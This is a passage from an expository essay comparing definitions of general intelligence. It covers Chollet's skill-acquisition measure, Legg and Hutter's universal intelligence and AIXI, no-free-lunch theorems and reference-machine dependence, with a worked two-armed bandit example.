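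Xu offers a more lenient version based on two axioms, that any intelligent system can learn, meaning that it can adapt to its environment, and that any intelligent system has limited memory and speed. A system adapts if, while the environment stays fairly stable, its performance by some measure tends to improve and its internal state changes in certain directions. Xu defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with limited resources, and *general* intelligence as the ability to do so in an open environment, where problems have no fixed boundaries and past regularities may stop holding. Limited knowledge and resources are bound to be insufficient in an open environment, so Xu regards this definition of general intelligence as almost equivalent to Wang's.

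Xu concludes that a microbe that can learn may be intelligent. A neural network is intelligent while a training procedure is adjusting it, but typical machine-learning systems show "no intelligence in the test stage". By this definition, the mole-sorting network was intelligent while its developers trained it, but not after they froze it and sent it to a clinic. Xu requires adaptation of any kind, not training in particular, so the definition does not make general intelligence depend on training. The hand-coded two-lever program also adapts, so it has a little intelligence, though not general intelligence.

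The verdict on the test stage fits the mole-sorter better than it fits a language model. When a language model learns an invented plural rule from examples in its input, its performance improves and its internal state changes, which is all that Xu's definition of adapting requires. The model's parameters stay fixed, but the definition doesn't mention parameters. So either language models can be intelligent at test time, or the definition needs another clause about how long the improvement must last.

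Another difficulty is that a system that already did everything perfectly could not improve, so it could not adapt in Xu's sense. An all-knowing version of Chen and colleagues' oracle would therefore have no intelligence under Xu's definition. Xu can reply that an open environment always produces surprises, which is probably right for any machine people could build. But then machines need to learn because the world keeps surprising them and their abilities are limited. Being good at many things requires learning under those conditions, but learning no longer looks like the essence of intelligence.

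Xu presents the axiom about learning as part of a minimal consensus, too intuitive to need further argument. Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions does not support this, since many of them mention neither learning nor adaptation.

### Being able to do and being able to learn

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv (2026) map competing definitions of general intelligence on two axes. The vertical axis runs from "do" at the bottom, for definitions that require a system to already be able to perform tasks, to "learn" at the top, for those that require it to be able to learn them. The horizontal axis shows the scope of the tasks: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do.

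They place their own proposal, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", near the top. A system with this intelligence can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They leave out the word "general" because they consider it misleading even for humans.

They argue that no system could meet a performance definition that demands strong performance at everything computable, because a system has finite energy, and the share for each task approaches zero if the system has to spread that energy over an infinite number of tasks. They also argue that testers can never finish assessing a performance definition, because the set of tasks keeps growing, whereas a learning definition comes with a clear metric.

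The point about energy holds against Legg and Hutter's definition if that definition demands strong performance everywhere, but not against OpenAI's, which covers a finite set of jobs. It also explains why learning is a good policy, since a learner only has to spend resources on the tasks that come up rather than prepare for every possible task in advance.

The point about measurement is weaker. Testers who measure how fast a system learns new tasks still have to choose the tasks, and they have as many to choose from as testers who measure performance. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the choice to tasks with "utility", but don't define the word. Prior knowledge also affects measurements of speed, because a system that can already do a task needs no time to learn it. Unless testers correct for this, they can't distinguish a system that learns fast from one that already knew a lot.

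#### Hassabis's reply

Goldfeder and colleagues deny that human learning is general. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the best chess player in history and so shows how far humans have adapted to chess. Ordinary computers now beat him easily. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is just much less bad than other people. Evolution made humans very adaptable in tasks that mattered for survival, and much less adaptable in other tasks.

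Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had already replied in December 2025 that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every computable environment. Hassabis argued that the human brain is general in a different sense, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable, like a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer). Goldfeder and colleagues answered that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain would be equivalent to a Turing machine even under ideal conditions, and they argue that real brains, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they can't see their own blind spots.

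Neither Hassabis nor Goldfeder and colleagues have the definition they need. With unlimited time and memory, even a cheap laptop can run any computable procedure, including every learning procedure anyone could write, so Hassabis's standard doesn't separate brains from laptops. Goldfeder and colleagues set a standard that nothing finite could meet. "General" is more useful as a relative term, like "tall". Humans can learn a far wider range of things than chimpanzees can, even though neither species will ever beat the best computers at chess.

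Hassabis and his opponents agree that a brain's generality, if it has any, lies in what it could *learn*. But the definition of AGI that Goldfeder and colleagues quote from Hassabis concerns what a system can *do*, namely pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. Nobody can do most of the things that a brain could learn to do, so every individual person would fail Hassabis's test for machines if it were applied to people without adjustment.

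### Chollet's measure

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a given task, either by writing their own knowledge into it or by feeding it unlimited data. He therefore distrusts benchmarks of skill, and defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks, taking account of its priors (whatever it brings to a task before any experience of it), its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Under this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice at tasks nobody told them about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

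Chollet splits what people usually call "the AI" into two parts. An "intelligent system" goes through a training phase and produces a "skill program", a frozen record of what the system can do at one task. Only the skill program is tested in the evaluation phase that follows. In his example, the intelligent system is the procedure that creates and trains networks to play games, and a skill program is the finished network for one game. Chollet calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence", which is again the distinction between solving and solution.

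The measure itself, with some of the subscripts removed, is

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD}{P + E}\,\right].$$

The average runs over all the tasks $T$ in the chosen scope. For each task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill the system has to reach, and $\omega_T$ is a weight that puts different tasks on a common scale. $C$ is a curriculum, one possible course of practice that gets the system to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability. The fraction divides generalization difficulty $GD$ by priors $P$ plus experience $E$.

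Chollet quantifies these three using algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. For each task, he considers the shortest program that would reach the required skill in the evaluation.

*Generalization difficulty* is the amount of new program text needed to turn the simplest program that does perfectly in practice into the program that solves the test, as a fraction of the second program's length. If a pupil practises adding positive numbers and the test contains only positive numbers, the difficulty is zero. If the test also contains negative numbers, the difficulty is above zero, because the simplest program for the practice sums does not need to handle minus signs.

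*Priors* are the fraction of the full solution that the system already contains at the start. Only relevant knowledge counts, so knowing the capital of Peru adds almost nothing to a system's priors for chess.

*Experience* is the relevant information that practice offers, added up over each step. Each step counts only information that would be new to the system at that point. Repeating a lesson adds nothing for a quick learner that took it in the first time, but it adds to the total for a slow learner that missed it, because the lesson is still new to that system. Experience can therefore exceed 1, although priors cannot.

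Chollet also wants the measure to reflect what he calls *developer-aware* generalisation, which is a system's ability to cope with situations that neither it nor its developers have met before. If a chess position is new to a program but its author foresaw that kind of position and wrote a rule for it, the author did the generalising. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC tests based on Chollet's ideas, includes the same condition in its definition of AGI as a system that can match humans in learning efficiency.

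The following simplified example uses a single task and a single curriculum, sets the weights to 1 and keeps the difficulty fixed at 0.8. Quick and Slow reach the same level of skill.

| | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Slow | 0.8 | 0.1 | 7.9 | 0.1 |

Quick's score is $0.8/(0.1+0.3) = 2.0$ and Slow's is $0.8/(0.1+7.9) = 0.1$. Under a performance definition, they would be equal at this task, but on Chollet's measure Quick is twenty times as intelligent.

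One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, although he finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet would hardly disagree, since he says that many definitions may be valid and that he wants one that helps researchers build better tests. His measure shows that a definition by learning can be exact, but it can't show that performance definitions are mistaken.

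### When the clock starts

Suppose someone starts measuring Slow near the end of its training, after 7.8 of its 7.9 units of experience. Slow now contains 0.7 of the solution, up from 0.1 at the start of training. Its priors are therefore 0.7 and its remaining experience is 0.1, so its score is $0.8/(0.7+0.1) = 1.0$. By this measure, Slow is ten times as intelligent as when it is measured from the start of training, although only the starting point of the measurement has changed.

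This happens because the two terms in the denominator count different things. Experience includes everything that practice offered, however often the system failed to take it in, while priors include only what the system retained. Wasteful training looks very expensive as experience and quite cheap as a prior. (In the full measure, difficulty depends on the practice examples, so moving the starting point would change that number too and the new score might be higher or lower than 1.0. There is no reason to expect the changes to cancel out.)

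The point at which we start measuring learning determines whether the definition depends on a system's origin. If measurement starts when each machine comes into existence, a copy of Gubrud's machine is more intelligent than the original, although the two behave identically. A defender of Chollet's measure could trace the copy's knowledge back to the original's schooling and count all of it. That would remove the difference between the two machines, but it would also make a system's intelligence depend on its history. If measurement instead starts at the beginning of the test for every system, training matters only through its lasting effects on the system. The definition is then independent of training but still requires learning.

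With language models, it isn't clear which part is the learner. On one reading, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished model is its skill program. The intelligence then belongs to the training code, and the model that people talk to has none, which is Xu's conclusion about the test stage. On another reading, the finished model is the intelligent system, because it can infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples in its input, and its behaviour after processing them is the skill program. The trillions of words it was trained on then count as priors. This makes it difficult to apply Chollet's proposal that tests should assume a stated set of priors and not be used on AI systems with more extensive ones, because a model trained on much of the internet has more extensive priors than a newborn child.

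Researchers could also disagree about which priors to count. Chollet counts knowledge about the world, but not inborn strategies for learning, such as assuming that causes come before effects or that the world has parts within parts. He says these strategies "are intelligence", so subtracting them would make no sense. He admits in a footnote that the boundary is subjective, since knowledge helps people learn.

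Lee and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that falls on this boundary. A critic of the AI and neuroscience researcher Steven Byrnes describes it in a post on the forum LessWrong. Before training a language model on text, Lee's team trained it to predict patterns on a grid. A different random rule governed each sequence, so the model had to infer the rule to continue the pattern. Although this material contained no words, the model later learned from text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one without the extra stage. About 160 million tokens (the small units that models read) of grid patterns gave it a better start than ten times as much ordinary web text. Most of the benefit disappeared when the team reset the attention layers.

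The grid patterns seem to have taught the model to infer rules from context, rather than any facts about language. On Chollet's account, that ability is part of intelligence and not a head start, but developers produced it through training. So a learning definition cannot treat training only as a way to give a system ready-made skills, because some training improves the ability to learn.

### Whether evolution is training

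Chollet measures human learning from birth. He relies on the theory of "core knowledge" from developmental psychology, which holds that people are born with four kinds of assumption. They expect the world to contain solid, lasting objects, and they expect some of those objects to be agents with goals. They also have a sense of small numbers, and a sense of distance, orientation, and inside and outside. Psychologists haven't settled the exact list. A fair test would assume these four and nothing that people acquire later, which rules out language, arrows and chess.

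If a model's training counts against it, evolution might also count against people. Byrnes's critic describes each organism's lifetime as a single trial in a much longer process of optimisation, with reproductive success as the objective. That process sounds like training because it happens before an individual's life begins and something like a reward guides it.

But evolution can't have set the connections in a human brain one at a time, as training sets a model's parameters. The human genome has roughly 3 billion base pairs. Each can be one of four letters and so carries at most 2 bits, for a total of about 6 billion bits. The brain has perhaps 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. Even if the whole genome described only the brain, there would be about one bit for every 25,000 synapses. Chollet similarly calls evolution an "extremely low-bandwidth" way of passing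 on information. It can record only features of the world that mattered for survival and stayed the same for a very long time.

So evolution has to work through general instructions, such as how to wire up a region of the brain, what should hurt, and how connections change with use. In machine learning, engineers make the corresponding decisions before training starts, when they choose a network's layout, learning rule and reward. Growth and experience during life set the strengths of most synapses, but childhood isn't training in the sense used here. Parents and teachers influence it, but nobody adjusts the parameters from outside. Children also act from their first day and adults go on learning, so there is no point where learning stops and use begins, and one could reasonably say that nature has no training phase.

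No moment in a language model's history corresponds to birth. Before training, its random parameters encode less knowledge than a newborn has, since newborns expect objects to persist. After training, they encode more facts than any adult knows. Whichever moment a tester chooses as the starting point, the same rule should apply to humans and models. A tester who counts all the text a model processed, including what it failed to absorb, should also count hundreds of millions of years of natural selection for humans, though most of it left no trace in the genome. A tester who counts only what evolution left behind in humans should likewise count only what the model retained from training.

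### How much practice humans and machines need

The dispute about starting points would matter less if machines were bad learners from any starting point. Many people think they are, and the raw figures are striking. Byrnes's critic begins with some of them:

- A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours. Companies train self-driving systems for years, on billions of miles of data.
- A person can become competitive at the video game StarCraft II in well under a year. DeepMind's AlphaStar imitated about 18 years' worth of human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years.
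- A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words. A leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens, which is on the order of 100,000 times as many.

The critic thinks most of this gap comes from comparing people who already know a great deal with networks that start from nothing. On this view, learning to drive takes far more than 30 hours, because teenagers build on nearly two decades of seeing, moving and watching other people.

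A 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues supports this. They gave people a simple video game and then removed the clues that players take for granted, by replacing meaningful objects with plain blocks, disguising the ladders, or turning the whole game on its side. When they hid the main visual clues to objects all at once, the time people needed to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, and people explored almost at random. A learning program tested on a smaller, related game did almost as well when the objects' identities were hidden, because it had never relied on such knowledge. So a good deal of what looks like quick learning in people is prior knowledge that happens to fit the task.

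Byrnes accepts that comparing 30 hours of lessons with a self-driving company's entire data set is unfair. He proposes instead giving any existing general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds to explore, then 30 hours in a real car. If the result could drive as well as a person, he argues, self-driving companies would have done this already, because it would be far easier than what they do now. Since they haven't, he concludes that the brain must be able to do something that no current algorithm can, even with the same data.

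His critic agrees that some ideas are still missing, but also blames the size of the computer. Larger networks generally need less data to reach a given level, and the one that steers a Tesla has to fit into 16 gigabytes of memory, so it is thousands of times smaller than a brain if one parameter counts as one synapse. The critic gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied driving. Two years of driving round the clock is still nearly 600 times as much as 30 hours.

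They also disagree about how much data a child gets. The critic argues that a child receives words along with sights, sounds and touch, and that the combined data may match or exceed a model's training data. Byrnes replies that people blind from birth are just as intelligent as anyone else, even though over 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, by his rough recollection. If the quantity of sensory data explained human intelligence, people who lack nearly all of it should be less intelligent.

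After training, a leading model can often pick up a new notation after seeing it once, and it can use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the documentation. But one commenter in the same discussion expects that without a further breakthrough, even a model that deserved to be called AGI would be "slow at learning deep skills". Byrnes's critic thinks systems may come to learn continually from few real interactions, but only if they do far more computation on each one, by rehearsing it and imagining what might have happened instead. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program, already works somewhat like this. After about two hours of play at each of a set of Atari games, it scored above the human benchmark on average, though it still did badly at some games that require long exploration before any reward.

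Whether that makes EfficientZero V2 an efficient learner depends on what one counts. Byrnes considers AlphaZero, which learned chess and other board games by playing 40 million games against itself. Even if AlphaZero needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have played the rest "in its head", he would still want to count all 40 million when comparing it with a person, since people rehearsing something in their heads take in little else. In Chollet's formula, imagined games would add nothing to experience, because they bring no new information from outside. The formula also doesn't penalize computation or network size. Wang and Xu mention limited resources, but they give no rate at which a system may trade data for computing time. So two people could both define intelligence as efficient learning, agree on every fact about EfficientZero V2, and still disagree about how intelligent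 it is.

Chen and colleagues don't think how well a system learns bears on general intelligence, because their slow-learning chess master plays as well as the quick one. They are right about chess, but if both masters took up Go tomorrow, most people would bet on the quick learner. Chen and colleagues could reply that their definition is about what a system can do now, while the bet is about what the masters will be able to do later. As a defense of a definition of *general* intelligence, this reply is weaker the more new games there are still to learn.

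## What follows from facing unknown environments

Most people would bet on the quick learner at Go because nobody knows which games will come next. A definition based on performance can require learning without mentioning it if it covers such unknown situations. A game with two levers is enough to show how.

### Ten rounds with two arms

A player faces a machine with two arms and pulls one of them in each of ten rounds. In environment A, arm 1 always gives a reward of 1 and arm 2 always gives 0. In environment B, the rewards are swapped. The two environments are equally likely, and the player doesn't know which one it is in. Its score is the average of the total rewards it would get in A and B.

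A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of observations and actions. Some policies ignore the history and settle in advance which arm to pull in each round. If such a policy pulls arm 1 in $n$ of the ten rounds, it wins $n$ in A and $10-n$ in B, so its average is

$$\frac{n + (10 - n)}{2} = 5.$$

Tossing a coin to choose the arms doesn't help, because that only mixes fixed sequences that each average 5.

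Another policy is to pull arm 1 first and switch permanently to arm 2 if arm 1 gives 0. This policy scores 10 in A, where it never switches, and 9 in B, where only the first pull gives 0, so it averages 9.5. No policy can average more, because the first pull is a blind guess worth 0.5 on average and the other nine can give at most 1 each.

| Policy | Wins in A | Wins in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
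| Always pull arm 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Arm 1 five times, then arm 2 five times | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Start with arm 1, switch after three losses | 10 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Start with arm 1, switch after one loss | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Know the environment, pull the arm that pays | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The scoring rule only adds up winnings, but a policy must respond to what has happened so far to average more than 5. Slow learning also lowers the score, as the third row shows. A player told which environment it is in can win all ten rounds without learning.

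The switching player's improvement counts as learning even though the instruction to switch was part of its policy from the start. The same is true of any learner, because a full description of a learning procedure specifies what it will do after every possible experience. The policy stays fixed while the behaviour improves, much as a language model with frozen parameters can pick up a rule from its prompt. Like the hand-coded two-lever program, the switching policy needs no training.

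The value of learning depends on how unsure the player is. If A has probability $q \ge 1/2$, the best policy that ignores its history is to pull arm 1 every time, which averages $10q$. The switching policy averages $10q + 9(1-q)$. Learning therefore adds $9(1-q)$ to the average, which is 4.5 when the two environments are equally likely, 0.09 when the player is 99% sure of A, and 0 when the player is certain of A.

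### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, extended this kind of average from two environments to every environment that a computer could simulate. They define the intelligence of an agent as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

- $\pi$ is the agent's policy.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. It may involve chance, but a program must be able to compute the probabilities.
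- $E$ is the set of all such environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the policy can expect to earn in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on a chosen "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program.
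- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits has about a millionth.

To fit the two-armed game into this scheme, we have to reward each win with 0.1 instead of 1. The player that always pulls arm 1 then averages 0.5, and the switching player averages 0.95. If the shortest programs for A and B are equally long, the formula weights them equally, as in the example.

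The weights are a version of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations should be preferred. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next. Legg and Hutter point out that the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. On an intelligence test, 10 is the correct answer because its rule is simpler. Similarly, an agent that favors simple explanations will tend to have a high $\Upsilon$.

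The only thing about the agent that Legg and Hutter's formula includes is its policy. They leave open how the agent arrives at its actions, and even allow it to be a human pushing buttons. Two agents that would act alike after every possible history therefore have the same universal intelligence, even if developers trained one for years and somebody wrote the other by hand. Unlike definitions such as Wang's, the formula also excludes computing resources. Legg and Hutter argue that nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

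The formula doesn't mention learning, but an agent must learn in order to score well. It starts without knowing which environment it is in, and nobody tells it the goal, so it has to find out what earns rewards, like a dog learning which trick gets it a treat. Most environments also have a mirror image in which the agent's actions have opposite effects, as B is the mirror image of A. Describing the swap usually takes only a few more bits, so the mirror image also contributes to the score. An agent that ignores its history tends to lose in the mirror image what it gains in the original.

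Legg and Hutter admit that teaching by reward mixes up solving a task with finding out what the task is. A system that follows spoken instructions perfectly but can't work out the task from rewards alone would do badly on their measure, which seems unfair. So part of the demand for learning comes from how they set up the measure. But a player in the two-armed game that was told to win as much as possible would still have to learn which arm pays.

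Legg and Hutter illustrate the measure with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. They say that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. They compare Deep Blue with a very simple learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward came next. The learner takes the action with the best record nine times out of ten, and otherwise it acts at random. They rank this learner above Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere, while chess takes a long program to describe and so has little weight in the measure. The argument is informal because no program can calculate $K$, so nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly.

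In any single environment, a program that doesn't learn may do as well as one that does. In one example, an agent can choose up or down and earns a reward whenever it switches actions. A simple learner misses this pattern because its table doesn't take its previous action into account, while a program that always alternates collects every reward. The program loses this advantage when performance in other environments also counts.

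Learning isn't enough for a high score either. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it then slides down and collects a reward more than five times as large as it would have earned by resting for both turns. An agent that has learned all of this but only considers its next reward will still stay at the bottom. Planning can therefore raise an agent's score, as learning can, but an agent that happens to act well from the first round also gets full credit. Legg and Hutter write that solving a difficult problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence, but their formula, unlike Chollet's, doesn't subtract experience or priors. Their definition measures performance, and it requires learning because of the range of environments it covers.

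### AIXI, a learner that nobody trains

The measure grew out of Hutter's earlier definition of an ideal agent called AIXI. AIXI starts by assigning every computable environment the probability weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. After each observation and reward, it shifts weight towards the environments that made them more probable. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward across all possible futures.

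If A and B were the only possible environments, AIXI would begin with equal odds, and both arms would look equally good. Suppose it tries arm 1. If arm 1 pays 0, the probability of A drops to zero and AIXI pulls arm 2 from then on. That is exactly the switching policy. (If it starts with arm 2, it follows the same policy with the arms reversed.)

No agent has a higher $\Upsilon$ than AIXI when $\Upsilon$ and AIXI are defined with the same reference machine. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because $\Upsilon$ is the expected reward under the starting weights and AIXI maximises it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the general result that an agent has maximal universal intelligence exactly when it acts optimally for the chosen weights. An agent that learns therefore gets the highest score, even though the definition of $\Upsilon$ does not refer to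 learning.

Nobody trains AIXI. Its starting weights are priors, but Hutter specified them by a formula, and no outside process sets them from data or reward. A generally intelligent agent without any training is therefore not a contradiction, though it may not be possible to build one. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate $K$, and even if the values of $K$ were known, working out the expectations would take far too much computation. Training may well be the only practical way to get anything close to AIXI.

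AIXI performs best on average, but not in every environment. In environment B, a player that always pulls arm 2 wins 10, one more than a switching player that starts with arm 1. Legg and Hutter give another example, in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Saying yes wins the note, so after a few rounds any sensible person will say yes every time. But the questioner plans to shoot whoever says yes in the thirteenth round, and a player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence lies in taking the actions most likely to succeed, given what the agent knows, which is why their measure averages over many environments.

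### No free lunch

An agent that doesn't know its environment needs to learn, but learning may not help. Suppose a fair coin decides which arm wins in each of the ten rounds. There are 1,024 equally likely sequences of winning arms, and earlier rounds don't help predict later ones. Every policy, including the switching policy, averages 5. The original game allowed only two of these sequences, arm 1 every time or arm 2 every time, so the player could learn from earlier rounds which arm would win later.

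The "no free lunch" theorems, which go back to work by David Wolpert and others in the 1990s, generalise this point. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, state one for programs that learn to sort items into classes from labelled examples. If all possible ways of labelling the items are equally likely, every program has the same expected error rate on items it hasn't seen. With $c$ classes, that rate is

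$$\frac{c-1}{c},$$

or one half when there are two classes, which is no better than guessing. The proof rests on the fact that under this assumption, the label of an unseen item is independent of all the labels seen so far. Lattimore and Hutter note how strange the assumption is. If the sky had been blue for a thousand years, it would still be as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the no free lunch theorems to argue against definitions of intelligence that cover everything computable, including Legg and Hutter's, which they label "Not Feasible". Legg and Hutter had already replied to this kind of criticism in 2007, pointing out that the standard theorems assume all problems are equally likely, while their measure, universal intelligence, gives simple environments more weight.

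The reply is correct. In optimisation, a program searches for the point with the best value. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe exactly when the basic theorem holds for a set of such problems. All the problems must be equally likely, and shuffling the values of any problem among its points must produce another problem in the set. If someone were looking for the highest point in a mountain range, a map with all its heights scrambled would have to be as likely as the real one. But real mountains have slopes, so neighbouring points have similar heights, and a climber can use that. Igel and Toussaint report that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

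Goldfeder and colleagues' point about finite energy also loses much of its force, because a system can get a high $\Upsilon$ without spreading its energy evenly over infinitely many environments. The weights in the formula add up to at most 1, so some finite set of environments accounts for at least 99% of the total weight. That set may still be far too large for any physical machine, and Goldfeder and colleagues are probably right that nothing anyone builds will come near the maximum. The measure can still be useful, because agents far below the maximum can have different scores.

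Dropping the assumption that all problems are equally likely isn't enough for one program to do better than another. Lattimore and Hutter mention that all programs still tie under some unequal distributions. They proved that a program can beat guessing when simple problems are more likely, but they call this first result "extremely weak" because the advantage might be tiny. A preference for simplicity can also fail if the examples are poorly chosen. In one of their cases, the items are the sixteen strings of four binary digits, from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is the first digit. If a learner sees only the first eight strings, which are all labeled 0, the simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. If the examples were selected at random, the learner would very likely find the right rule.

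Whether a preference for simplicity suits the actual world is an empirical question. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that it does. The chance that any program can compress a long random string of binary digits by 20 digits or more is at most about 1 in 524,000, but they could greatly compress the labels in most of the real datasets they examined. They also reshaped tables of data on airline delays and advertising clicks into images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones, even though the tables have no spatial structure.

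This is good evidence that one learner can handle very different kinds of data, but weaker evidence about the world as a whole, because people mostly collect datasets in which they expect to find patterns. Without relying on past experience, nobody can show that simple patterns will continue, which is Hume's problem of induction. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), building on an analysis by Sterkenburg and Grünwald, sensibly argues that a learning method can be justified relative to the assumptions built into it, but that no set of assumptions is justified regardless of what the world is like.

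The theorems therefore rule out a learner that does well in every possible world, but they don't show that a definition of general intelligence has to mention training. An agent needs priors that fit its world, but evolution, a programmer or a training process could supply them. Some priors may come from the agent's design, since Goldblum and colleagues found that untrained language models with random parameters favour simple sequences.

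### Rigging the reference machine

The length of the shortest program for an environment depends on the language it is written in, which the reference machine sets. For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters, because any such machine can run a translator for any other, so switching machines changes $K$ by no more than the length of a translator. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a switch could change which of two agents counted as more intelligent, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

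Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. (Marcus Hutter also co-authored the paper they criticize.) They start with any policy that a computer can carry out, such as doing nothing, and construct an environment that punishes deviation from it. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of all environments. After the first deviation, it gives zero reward forever, which they call "hell". They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that it receives nearly all the weight.

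In their construction, the enforcing environment gets a weight of $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and the ordinary mixture gets $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. An obedient agent sees the same things in both, so its experience never shifts the balance between them. The enforcing environment keeps a share of

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + \varepsilon/2} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon},$$

which is about 99% if $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Disobedience can pay only in the remaining 1%, so it has an expected reward of less than 0.01. If AIXI uses these weights and expects more than 0.01 from obeying, it will obey, and it will never discover whether hell exists.

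Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, some reference machine gives it a universal intelligence arbitrarily close to the maximum. On one such machine, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy. They also prove that an AIXI built with one machine can score close to the minimum when the measure uses another. This happens when the measure's machine gives almost all the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to permanent reward.

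Their "indifference" construction is instead a machine that makes all policies equally good for an agent that cares only about a fixed number of rounds. In the two-armed game, this would amount to tossing a fair coin in each round to decide whether to reverse the player's choice of arm. Every policy would then average 5, just as it does when a coin toss determines which arm pays.

These results undermine the idea that the formula gives one objective ranking of all agents. They also limit what it implies about learning, because on a suitably chosen machine an agent can get a nearly perfect score without learning anything. In the two-armed game, for example, if A has a probability of 99.9%, a player that always pulls arm 1 averages 9.99 out of 10, and a learner can add only 0.009. Choosing one of Leike and Hutter's machines is like assigning A such a high probability. The results don't make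 training any more relevant, however, because the formula depends only on the policy, whichever machine one chooses.

Excluding such machines, which Leike and Hutter themselves call unnatural, requires a definition of a natural machine, and that is hard to give. One suggestion is to require short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and some standard one. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the machine that enforces a policy needs only 7 extra bits to run programs written for the standard machine. The translator in the other direction is longer, but a simple policy like doing nothing adds very little to its length. The rule would therefore have to be very strict to exclude the rigged machine, and someone would still have to choose the standard machine. Markus Müller had earlier looked for a natural weighting of machines based on how easily they simulate each other, but no stable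 weighting exists.

Another reply is to change the agent so that it explores more. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, a variant that eventually does about as well as possible, on average over time, whichever reference machine it uses. But to do so, it must sometimes take actions that it already considers very likely to be disastrous. It can also meet this standard by getting stuck in a trap, where even the best available action may earn almost nothing. Making a better agent also doesn't determine which reference machine the measure should use.

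Across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere, so looking for such an agent cannot replace weighting the environments. For any policy, Leike and Hutter can construct environments that reward it and punish other policies. Some environments would favor even a thermostat. Comparing a human with a thermostat without weights therefore depends on leaving some environments out, which performance definitions limited to tasks that people care about already do.

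With a limited set of environments, learning can be necessary whatever weights the environments have. In the two-armed game, every policy that ignores its history does worse than one of the two switching policies in at least one environment, and no better in the other. The best policy therefore always involves learning, unless the player is certain which environment it is in.

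## Whether intelligence and the ability to learn come apart

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to learn to do well in it. If human intelligence works similarly, people who score highly on intelligence tests should also be good learners. Psychologists have tested this prediction, and their results are relevant here because humans are the only examples of general intelligence that nearly everyone accepts.

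### Gains from practice

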